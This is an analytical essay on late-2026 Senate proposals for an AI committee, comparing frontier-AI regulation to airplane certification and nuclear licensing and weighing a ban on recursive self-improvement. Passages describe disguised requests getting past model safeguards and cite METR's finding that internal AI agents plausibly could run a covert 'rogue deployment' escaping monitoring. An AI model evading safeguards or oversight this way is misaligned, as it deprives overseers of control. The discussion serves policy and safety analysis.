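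Hickenlooper writes that the committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests". A Republican could fairly read this as a plan to use the Senate's money and subpoenas to prepare for the 2028 election. In polls before the midterms, neither party had a clear advantage on AI, so Republicans still have something to lose. They could also filibuster the plan, and Democrats need either four Republican votes or a deal with Thune to get past that.

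The letter's audience explains some of its wording. Hickenlooper was writing to two Democrats about who should lead the Democrats, and he closed by asking for "an open discussion within our caucus". A senator making the same case to Thune would leave out the sentence about positioning. But Hickenlooper's office published the letter, so Republicans can quote it whenever the resolution comes up.

His record is much less partisan than the letter. Two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, joined him in reintroducing the Future of AI Innovation Act. The 2023 bill that he and Luján introduced had three Republican sponsors, including Thune. Thune's sponsorship makes it unlikely that he objects to Senate action on AI in principle, though he might still not support a committee, which would have a Democratic chair.

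Some Republicans also showed interest in AI safety shortly before the election. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Hawley was pressing for a vote the following week on his bill with Blumenthal. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that the process might not be quick. Republicans have since lost nine Senate seats. Some may now be more eager to act on an issue that worries voters, while others may see little reason to help the new majority look effective.

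The election also made Gallego's offer less attractive to Republicans. In September they had a chance of chairing the committee, but now the best they can expect is a vice chair or co-chair. Democrats would probably have to make bigger concessions to win their support.

Those concessions would weaken the partisan case for the committee, because Republicans who helped run it would share the credit for its achievements, and Democrats would get less of the advantage that Hickenlooper described. He should be willing to accept that, because a committee with only Democratic support might never get past a filibuster, and if it did, Republicans could more easily dismiss its findings when the Senate voted on AI bills.

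## Hickenlooper's outline for regulating frontier AI like nuclear weapons and airplanes

Three days before writing to Schumer and Van Hollen, Hickenlooper gave an interview about the kind of rules frontier AI might need. He spoke remotely on November 16 to the Fortune 500 Innovation Forum, a business conference in Detroit. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported four main points:

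- The United States should stay ahead of China in frontier AI.
- The government should set safeguards, as it does for other dangerous technologies.
- AI systems may not need an unlimited ability to improve themselves.
- Data centers should pay for the grid upgrades they make necessary.

Hickenlooper's outline comes from his answers to a journalist's questions, with no bill or written framework behind it. "We regulate nuclear weapons," he said. "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service." He then said that "we need to look at" which safeguards AI should have. This was vaguer than Fortune's headline, which was about regulating frontier models "like nuclear weapons and airplanes". He used the two examples to show that the government already regulates dangerous technology, and he did not say that AI law should copy either one. Both examples are still worth testing as templates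 for AI law, because they would lead to very different laws.

On self-improvement, he said, "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited." He worried about machines "reinventing themselves" outside the "fence line" of the domain they are supposed to stay in. By November 19 he was asking the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them". A ban is much stronger than a limit, though he hedged both times. He also left China out of the letter, after telling the Detroit audience it was good that AI companies were "pushing as fast as they can".

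### Data-center costs

The data-center proposal is the only one of the four that has become law. Hickenlooper backed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a nearly 500-page bill that speeds up federal approval of energy projects and other infrastructure. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to begin debate on it, a procedural step that needed 60 votes (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). Luján, Van Hollen and Hickenlooper's Colorado colleague Michael Bennet voted no.

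Their votes do not show that they wanted households to pay for data centers, since many Democrats objected to other parts of the bill, especially its limits on court review and changes to environmental law. Jeff Merkley of Oregon also complained that Republicans had blocked amendments, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19, the day of Hickenlooper's letter. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Trump signed it two days later.

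Hickenlooper said in Detroit that data centers would "completely" bear the cost of new power lines and substations. The law is slightly less definite, requiring large computing sites, including cryptocurrency mines, to pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules for sharing those costs. How much data centers will have to pay won't be clear until the commission finishes its rules.

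The office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write the bill, cited an estimate that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reported that this is roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy, so data centers would have paid about $20 billion anyway.

This was the easiest part of the outline to turn into law because regulators can calculate the cost of a substation and charge someone for it. They have no comparable unit for measuring the safety of a model.

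### The VET AI Act

Hickenlooper has worked longer on who should check AI companies' safety claims. On July 31, 2025, he and Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, reintroduced his VET AI Act, a bill on voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. The first version had passed the Commerce Committee but went no further. Capito praised the voluntary approach in a release from her office.

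The bill would also require the commerce secretary to appoint a panel of no more than 20 people within 90 days of the guidelines, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. The panel would advise on what qualifications evaluators need and how to accredit them. It would have a year to report, so its recommendations, which someone would still have to act on, could arrive as late as 15 months after the guidelines.

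The new version has done worse than the old one. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) showed no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 25* (2026) lists ten bills for the committee's September 16 meeting, and the VET AI Act is not among them. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will expire, and Hickenlooper would have to introduce it a third time.

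He should find allies if he does. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, who wants a joint committee on AI, both signed on to the VET AI Act in February 2026. But the bill is much weaker than the rules he described in Detroit. A company could skip the evaluation, or fail it and release the model anyway, whereas an airplane maker must have its design checked and no airline can carry passengers on a plane that fails.

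### How the government approves an airplane

A manufacturer normally needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an airline can carry passengers on a new airliner.

The type certificate approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety standards apply and how the company will show that it meets them. Engineers then bend the wings under loads far beyond normal, shut down engines in flight and work out what would happen if each important part failed. The production certificate approves the factory and confirms that the company can build the same design reliably. Each plane then gets an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

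Oversight continues after that. Airlines report defects, the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so Congress allows it to authorize some of a manufacturer's employees to make checks and approve documents on the agency's behalf. This saves a great deal of time and uses the people who know the plane best, but their employer loses money if they delay the plane.

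The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Boeing added software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not learn that Boeing later made the software more powerful, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2020 Congress tightened supervision of manufacturers' employees who do checks for the FAA and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

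The FAA also approved the MAX as an amendment to the type certificate Boeing obtained for the original 737 in 1967, so the MAX was legally a new version of an old plane. An amendment lets engineers focus on what has changed, which is sensible as long as everyone knows what those changes are and how they affect the rest of the plane.

### Taking one AI model through the same process

If Congress passed an airplane-style law, a company that wanted to sell a new frontier model would apply for the equivalent of a type certificate. The model might be an office assistant that can write code, read a customer's files and send email.

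Testers would first find out what the model can do. Hickenlooper's letter mentions cyberattacks and biological risks, so they would check whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen or break into a power company's network. Next they would try to get around its safeguards, since a model may answer a disguised request that it would refuse if asked plainly. They would also give it long tasks and check whether it stayed within its instructions, which is roughly what Hickenlooper meant by a fence line.

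Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. For airliners, the FAA wants failures that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody proves this with test flights because it would take too long. If a test fleet has no such failures, the true rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about three divided by the number of hours flown. Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion hours, or more than 800 years for a thousand planes each flying ten hours a day.

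Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A frontier model does not have separate parts with known failure rates. A company can add protections, such as a filter on requests and a monitor on answers, but the same trick may get past both. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the model look much safer than it is.

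Testing alone would give the AI company only limited evidence that its model is safe. Three million randomly chosen conversations without a dangerous answer would show a failure rate below about one in a million. But attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, and once one of them finds a weakness, they can all use it. A regulator could set a practical standard, such as requiring that a skilled team fail to get usable weapons instructions after trying for a month. That test would be useful, but much weaker than the one airplanes have to pass.

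The company's staff know the model best, as Boeing's engineers knew the MAX, but there is already some evidence that an AI company's public assessment of itself can be more confident than its private one. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report expressed less certainty. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read that version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

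In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. None of this is nearly as serious as what Boeing did, and Anthropic chose to give METR access. But both times METR was less reassured than the company, which is a good argument for the independent evaluators Hickenlooper wants.

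Independent evaluators would need legal backing. METR had to accept Anthropic's right to redact its findings, whereas an airplane maker cannot withhold test results from the FAA to hide them from competitors. Under an airplane-style law, evaluators could give the regulator their full findings and publish a shorter version.

The other two certificates are easier to adapt. Every copy of a model is identical, so the AI version of a production certificate would instead cover security against theft, monitoring for misuse and a way to shut the model off. The airworthiness certificate would apply to each use of the model. A regulator might approve the model for drafting letters but want more tests before letting it run a hospital's computers.

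Then the company updates the model. An airplane design may stay in production for decades, but AI companies change their models all the time, and the law would have to say which changes need a new approval. One possible set of rules is:

| Change | Closest airplane equivalent | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the app | Repainting the cabin | Nothing |
| Different safety filter | New warning system | Safeguards |
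| Extra training on computer code | More powerful engines | Dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| Permission to make payments | A new kind of operation | Behavior with the new tool |
| New model trained from scratch | New airplane | Everything |

Congress could instead base the trigger on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. But that would miss changes that take little computing power, such as an altered filter or a new permission, and either could make a model much more dangerous. It would be safer to run a short set of tests on every update and a full review when the results move by more than a fixed margin. Companies would dislike the extra work, and some would design updates to stay just inside the margin.

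An AI regulator would also have to work much faster than an aviation regulator. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and got it in 2017. An AI model that waited five years would be obsolete, so its review would have to finish in weeks or a few months. That may be possible for a narrow set of questions. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, but it mostly studied one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

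AI is easier to regulate than airplanes in one respect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere within minutes, while grounding a fleet strands passengers around the world. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run them, and neither the company nor the government can recall the copies. Hickenlooper's letter asks how to promote open-source AI, and he will have to decide whether models that cannot be recalled should pass stricter tests before release.

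### Models used only inside a company

Hickenlooper spoke of rules that apply before a plane goes "into service", which is when most of the danger from a passenger jet begins. A frontier model can be dangerous earlier, because a company may use it for its own research for months before selling it, or without ever selling it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A law that applied only to products would not cover those agents.

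Aviation law does address this problem, though Hickenlooper didn't mention how. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight, and the FAA restricts where it can fly and who can be on board. An AI law could similarly require a permit before a company uses a new model internally. The permit might keep the model off the open internet, require a person to approve certain actions and require the company to report any attempt by the model to escape monitoring.

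Some senators have already proposed covering this stage. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes a framework that Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published in 2024 for federal oversight of frontier AI's hardware, development and deployment. It would have applied only to the largest and most advanced models, and only to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Since it included development, it could have covered a model that never went on sale. Hickenlooper would need something similar, because self-improvement, which worries him most, happens inside the companies.

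### Nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors

Hickenlooper's other comparison, to nuclear weapons and airplanes, combines two regulatory systems that have little in common. The government owns the country's nuclear weapons instead of licensing companies to sell them. It pays contractors to run the laboratories that design the weapons and makes it a crime for anyone else to build one. Regulating frontier AI this way would mean taking over the leading companies' most advanced work or banning it outside government. Hickenlooper has proposed neither, and the interest in competition and open-source AI he expressed in his letter suggests he does not want either.

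Civilian reactors are a much better fit. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under government control and set up the joint committee that Slotkin takes as her model. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors if they had a license. Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor's design and site before construction starts, and stations inspectors permanently at the plants.

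Three features of reactor licensing would help with problems that airplane certificates handle badly:

- The regulator gets involved before anyone builds the machine. For AI, that would mean reviewing the company's plans before a large training run.
- Inspectors work at the site and can see what the company does between formal reviews, including with models it has not released.
- Plant owners can make minor changes on their own, but must ask first if a change would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. That is close to what an AI law would need for updates.

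The obvious objection is delay. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build two new reactors and received their license in 2012, and the first reactor began commercial operation in 2023. Construction problems caused most of the delay after 2012, but even four years of review would be far too long for an AI model.

Nuclear technology is also easier to track than AI. Reactors are enormous, and their fuel is scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can count it, whereas a thief could carry a trained model away on a few storage drives. The advanced chips used for training are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear fuel, which may be why Romney and the other senators included hardware. But a regulator that tracked chips would learn only who could train a large model, not whether the model was safe.

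### Why recursive self-improvement is hard to define

Recursive self-improvement has two parts: AI does research that produces better AI, and each generation speeds up the next. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new generation of AI. If AI doubles the speed of research only once, later generations take 6 months each. If every generation doubles it again, they take 6 months, then 3 months, then 6 weeks, and in theory the company could develop an unlimited number of generations within two years of starting.

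In practice, something would slow this down, such as a shortage of chips or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One of the main disagreements about AI risk is how soon that would happen. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", Gioino reported. Alan Chan, a lead coauthor, said that valid safety mechanisms were not in place.

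The best public evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

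The first part of recursive self-improvement is already under way at one leading company, but the assessment does not establish whether the second part is. A single doubling could be a one-time gain or the first in a series, and only repeated measurements could show which. That is a reason for Congress to require regular measurements now, before it has agreed on what to ban.

A law could forbid a company to develop AI at more than, say, twice the earlier rate. METR's figures show how hard that would be to enforce. Its main measure, a version of a benchmark index, put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic could be breaking the law or comfortably within it, depending on the analyst's choices, and any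 company in that position would go to court.

Congress would also have to decide whether to count all acceleration or only the part AI causes. More staff and more chips also speed up research, and few people would call that self-improvement. But separating AI's contribution from these other causes takes judgment, and METR called its 80 percent figure substantially uncertain.

Banning AI from developing its successor without human approval would avoid the measurement problem. It would fit Hickenlooper's worry about systems that advance "autonomously", but it might not change much. If AI agents proposed a thousand experiments, ran them and recommended a design, a manager could approve the result in an afternoon, and the company would have obeyed the rule even though people did almost none of the research. A stricter rule requiring people to do most of the research would outlaw some of what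 the companies do now, and someone would have to decide whether an engineer who corrects AI-written code has written it.

A limit on the computing power that AI agents may use for research would be easier to check. Reactor licenses similarly set a maximum power level, which the owner needs permission to raise. But computing power is a weaker measure of danger than reactor output, because a small amount of computing could produce an important discovery. The limit would also need an exception for safety research, and companies would be tempted to label as much of their work as possible that way.

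Of these options, the cap on computing combined with human approval of each large training run looks the most workable, because inspectors could check both. It is also closer to the limit Hickenlooper suggested in Detroit than to the ban in his letter.

Any effective limit would slow American companies down, but Hickenlooper also wants them to stay ahead of China. METR's figures give a rough idea of the size of the slowdown. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. A complete ban on that help would therefore cut the company's speed by more than a third. Hickenlooper could argue that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the systems that provide it, or that China should accept the same limit. He made neither argument in the interview or the letter, so his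 outline leaves the conflict between the two goals unresolved.

Congress also lacks most of the evidence it would need to choose a limit. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern about publishing the evidence, but a poor reason to keep it from lawmakers who are deciding whether to ban the work. A select committee or an existing one could ask to see it if it had subpoena power and secure rooms. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so senators would also need technical staff who could judge between them.

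## The case for a joint committee of the House and Senate

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper in a three-page letter dated November 22, which he published the next day. He agreed that AI required a new committee, but he wanted it to include House members, and he did not want the Senate to wait for it before passing AI bills.

### Van Hollen's three steps

Van Hollen sorted his agenda into "three buckets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), a blog post that quotes the letter at length:

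1. Move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate immediately.
2. Create a bipartisan joint committee to coordinate the response to AI.
3. Strengthen the existing committees' oversight.

The bills in the first step would require independent evaluation of the leading companies' models and practices, make developers liable for the risks they create, and tighten export controls. Others would protect households from higher electricity costs and crack down on AI-assisted fraud. Giella reported that Van Hollen also wanted more transparency about the AI industry's financing. He aimed to enact basic safety measures within 100 days, or by about mid-April 2027.

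On safety, Van Hollen's plan goes well beyond Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, which would only produce voluntary guidelines. It would also hold companies responsible for models they never intend to release, so it covers internal research that a product law would miss. But liability is an awkward tool for that, because courts normally make a company pay after it has harmed someone, and a dangerous internal model may not have harmed anyone yet. Congress would probably need a regulator that could fine a company for taking the risk. Van Hollen named no such agency, and Bot Mutiny points out that the letter also has no bill text, cost estimate or penalty.

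He was more tentative about recursive self-improvement, writing that the joint committee should "urgently examine whether to prohibit" it. Giella summarizes him as calling for legislation to prohibit it, but the quoted wording is weaker and close to Hickenlooper's request to "consider" a ban.

This is a sensible way to divide the work. Senators have discussed outside evaluation for years and could vote on it soon, but they would struggle even to define the research a ban should cover. This division also partly addresses the worry that a new committee would become an excuse for delay, though a senator who disliked the evaluation bill could still ask to hear from the committee first.

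### Why both chambers have to agree

The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so the Senate cannot appoint House members to a committee or refer House bills to it. Congress can create a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which needs only the approval of both chambers, or by passing a law.

| | Senate select committee | Joint committee by concurrent resolution | Joint committee by law |
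|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | Simple majority, but 60 votes to end a filibuster | Same | Same |
| House | No vote | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| President | No role | No role | Must sign, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrides a veto |
| Power to make companies report regularly | No | No | Yes, if Congress includes it |

The House vote should not be difficult if Jeffries wants the committee, because Democrats will have the majority and House rules let a majority cut off debate. In the Senate, Schumer would need the same four Republicans, or the same deal with Thune, as for a select committee. The two chambers would then have to agree on the committee's size, budget and chair. Committee chairs in both chambers could also object to losing authority, which roughly doubles the number of people with a reason to resist.

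A law would make the committee stronger, but Trump would have little reason to sign one that helped a Democratic Congress investigate his administration's handling of AI.

### One record and one staff

According to Giella, Van Hollen argued for the joint committee by saying that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. That point supports Hickenlooper's committee equally well, and it doesn't explain why the House should be included.

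A better reason for a joint committee is that a bill has to pass both chambers, which divide AI policy differently. The Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, but the Foreign Affairs Committee handles them in the House. A bill like the VET AI Act, which assigns work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, goes to the Commerce Committee in the Senate and usually to the Science Committee in the House. A Senate select committee could spend a year bringing senators to an agreement, and House members who had heard none of its witnesses could then start again.

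With a joint committee, executives would testify once to members of both chambers. The same cleared staff could read the classified test results and the unredacted company reports. Members could then introduce identical bills in the House and Senate, which would save time when the chambers have to settle differences between their bills.

Sharing staff may matter even more. Few people can judge whether an AI company's safety evidence is sound, and the companies pay them far more than Congress does. If the House and Senate each built a team, they would compete for the same small group.

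Congress already has a good example of a shared staff in the Joint Committee on Taxation, which employs economists, lawyers and accountants. They estimate how much money a tax bill would raise or lose, and the tax-writing committees of both chambers use their figures. The joint committee does not report bills. A joint committee on AI could likewise estimate what a testing requirement would cost, or explain what a proposed definition of frontier AI would cover, without taking any legislation away from Commerce.

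Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised both chambers on science and technology from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) blames Newt Gingrich, then speaker of the House, for the closure and argues for rebuilding Congress's in-house expertise. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could revive the office by restoring its funding. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office and could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

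That would provide much of the expected benefit of a joint committee without a fight over jurisdiction. But the office was built for careful studies that often took a year or more, and AI can change a lot in that time. It would work better as a source of staff and analysis for a committee than as a replacement for one.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Slotkin's model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was probably the most powerful joint committee Congress has ever had. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. The act also sent it every bill in either chamber that was mainly about atomic energy. Today's four permanent joint committees, on the economy, taxation, printing and the Library of Congress, have no comparable authority.

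The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write a bill once and report the same text to the House and the Senate. If the chambers passed different versions, the committee's own members usually negotiated the compromise. The 1946 law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". From 1963 the committee also handled the yearly authorization for all of the commission's spending. Because much of the subject was secret, other members of Congress had trouble challenging what the committee told them.

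Its members used this power to push the commission to do more. Brien McMahon, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the committee, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1956 Democrats on the committee thought private companies were building power reactors too slowly and backed a bill to make the government build them itself, but the House defeated it.

Critics came to see the committee as an ally of the commission and the industry it was supposed to oversee. The commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and the committee cared a great deal about promotion. In 1957 the committee produced the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million. Private insurers would cover $60 million of that, and the government promised to pay the rest.

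The liability cap had a serious purpose, since companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The law also guaranteed some money for victims. But a cap like this is close to the opposite of Van Hollen's plan to make AI developers answer for the risks they create. A powerful joint committee on AI might well hear the same argument from AI companies and accept it.

The committee was sometimes a tough overseer. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit without publishing its safety advisers' doubts about the design. Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the joint committee, was furious, and the 1957 law required the commission to publish its advisers' reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications.

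By the early 1970s, though, some of the government's own scientists doubted that the emergency cooling systems in reactors would work, and critics thought the committee was too ready to defend the commission. The critics had few other places in Congress to complain, because one committee controlled the legislation in both chambers.

In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency. The joint committee kept responsibility for both. Then several of its senior members left Congress, including John Pastore, the senator who had proposed the Church Committee. In January 1977 the House changed its rules to take away the committee's power over House bills. The Senate divided the subject among its committees a month later, and Congress formally abolished the joint committee that year. Reformers wanted tougher oversight, but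 other committees also wanted a share of energy policy, which had become much more important since the 1973 oil embargo.

An AI committee with the same legal powers as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would be weaker in practice, because AI companies do not depend on Congress for money the way the Atomic Energy Commission did. It could still get too close to the industry, especially if it relied on companies for voluntary briefings and hired its experts from them.

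Congress could reduce that danger by letting other committees share responsibility for the committee's bills and by rotating its members. The Senate tried both with its Intelligence Committee, limiting senators to eight years on the committee, but dropped the limit in 2004 because members were leaving just as they had learned the subject. An AI committee would face the same tradeoff, and it would probably be worse because what members learned would go out of date faster.

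### The Joint Economic Committee

Congress created a very different joint committee in the same year through the Employment Act of 1946. Now called the Joint Economic Committee, it has ten senators and ten representatives. It studies the economy, holds hearings and responds to the president's annual economic report, but it cannot report bills.

The committee has already worked on AI. Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, records a June 2024 hearing on AI's potential to help the economy and improve government. Topics ranged from automating healthcare paperwork to training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data. Heinrich, the New Mexico Democrat, chaired the hearing, with Rep. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, as vice chair.

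The chair and vice chair came from different parties because Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. The two chambers take turns providing the chair, and the vice chair comes from the majority party in the other chamber. If Van Hollen's committee copied this arrangement and Democrats controlled both chambers in 2027, both posts would go to Democrats. The committee would then lack the bipartisan leadership he wants, whereas Republicans could expect the vice chair on a Senate committee modeled on Intelligence.

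An advisory committee can still uncover something important. In 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost analyst for the Air Force, told a Joint Economic subcommittee that the C-5A transport plane could cost about $2 billion more than planned. The testimony embarrassed the Pentagon and made the plane a symbol of waste. But the Air Force then eliminated Fitzgerald's job, and the committee had no power to cut the program's budget. An engineer at an AI company might consider both the publicity and the lost job when deciding whether to testify.

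The Joint Economic Committee could also start AI hearings in January without a vote to create a new committee. Jobs, power prices and the AI industry's financing are economic issues it could cover. Biological weapons and escaped AI agents fall outside its subject, so it could take on some of a new committee's work but not replace it.

### Which model Van Hollen seems to want

Van Hollen's committee would resemble the Joint Economic Committee more than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He wants it to examine problems, hear from a range of experts and help develop bipartisan legislation, but he never asked for it to receive or report bills. His third step is to strengthen the standing committees, and a committee that controlled all AI legislation, as the atomic energy committee controlled nuclear legislation, would weaken them.

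Slotkin supported Van Hollen for leader, but the precedent she cited implies a much more powerful committee. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, proposes a joint select committee to deal with the danger of automated AI research, a much narrower subject than Van Hollen's. Supporters of a joint committee agree that it should include members of both chambers, but have not yet agreed on what it should do.

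### The proposal after December 1

Van Hollen cannot schedule a vote on his own plan, but the leadership vote was a poor test of support for it. *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that Adam Hamilton, the new senator from Kansas, backed Van Hollen despite disagreeing with him on some issues. Other senators may have wanted Schumer as leader while preferring Van Hollen's approach to AI.

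Van Hollen can still submit a concurrent resolution, and as a member of the Appropriations Committee he can push for money to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment. ABC News reported that he and Schumer both said after the vote that they were ready to work together. Schumer would give up fairly little by offering him a joint committee, but the House would also have to agree to it.

Neither Schumer nor Jeffries appears to have endorsed a joint committee by December 6. Schumer's spokesperson responded to Van Hollen's plan on November 23 by promising "comprehensive legislation" and saying that Schumer had worked for months with the incoming committee chairs, Giella reported. The statement did not mention any new committee.

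House Democrats have been preparing their own plan. Rep. Ted Lieu of California told the Miami Herald that a Democratic commission on AI would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. If the framework includes a joint committee, Van Hollen will have the House partner he needs. If it sends AI bills to the House's existing committees, a Senate select committee will be much easier to create than a joint one.

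## The case for leaving AI to the existing committees

Van Hollen wanted to create a joint committee and strengthen the existing ones, but some senators would rather rely on the existing committees alone. Those committees can already hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and send AI bills to the floor. Having them do more work on AI would not take a new resolution that Republicans could filibuster.

The best argument for leaving AI to the Senate's existing committees is that they did little to restrict it in 2025 and 2026 because of who ran them. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions. If the majority didn't want restrictions, different committees would not have produced any. Democrats are about to take over the chairs, so they could try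 running the existing committees before spending January debating a new one.

The Commerce Committee would benefit most from a change of chair. Its current chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, released a "light-touch" AI framework in September 2025 that could override state regulations, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" at an earlier hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

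Maria Cantwell of Washington is the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and likely next chair. In 2024 she led the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the government's AI Safety Institute into law, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Hickenlooper and Luján, two of the senators asking for a select committee, cosponsored the bill, so they will probably have an ally in charge of the standing committee that matters most to them.

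But Cantwell was already chair in 2024, and the bill still stalled after her committee approved it. Neither a friendly chair nor a select committee would keep a bill from stalling at that stage.

### What Wyden, Cruz and the incoming chairs objected to

The Associated Press reported on November 20 that some Democrats preparing to chair committees worried that Hickenlooper's proposed panel would complicate years of work. A bill that has Republican cosponsors by January has usually been through a long negotiation, which a new committee with its own members and staff could reopen.

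Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is in line to chair the Finance Committee, reasonably wanted specifics. Finance handles taxes, trade and Medicare, and AI could come up in bills on any of them. Wyden cannot tell from the letter whether Finance would keep those bills.

Cruz rejected the idea more firmly, saying that moving AI "makes no sense". His objection assumes that a select committee would take AI away from Commerce, which Hickenlooper has not proposed. Cruz does not seem to mind new advisory bodies, since News From The States names him in its coverage of a bipartisan bill for a commission to advise Congress on AI. He also has a policy reason to prefer the present arrangement, because the sponsors of the select committee want stricter rules than he does.

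Cruz's opposition matters even though his party lost. Democrats still need four Republican votes, and other Republicans may follow Cruz because he has led their work on AI. Democrats who hope to negotiate an AI law with him may also decide that a committee is not worth a quarrel with him.

### Which committees handle AI now

At least eight Senate committees have a substantial claim to part of AI policy. The new chairs are not official yet. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client guide from the law firm Jenner & Block, says seniority has historically counted most in choosing chairs, so the names below are mostly the senior Democrats on each committee.

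| Committee | An example of its AI work | Expected chair |
|---|---|---|
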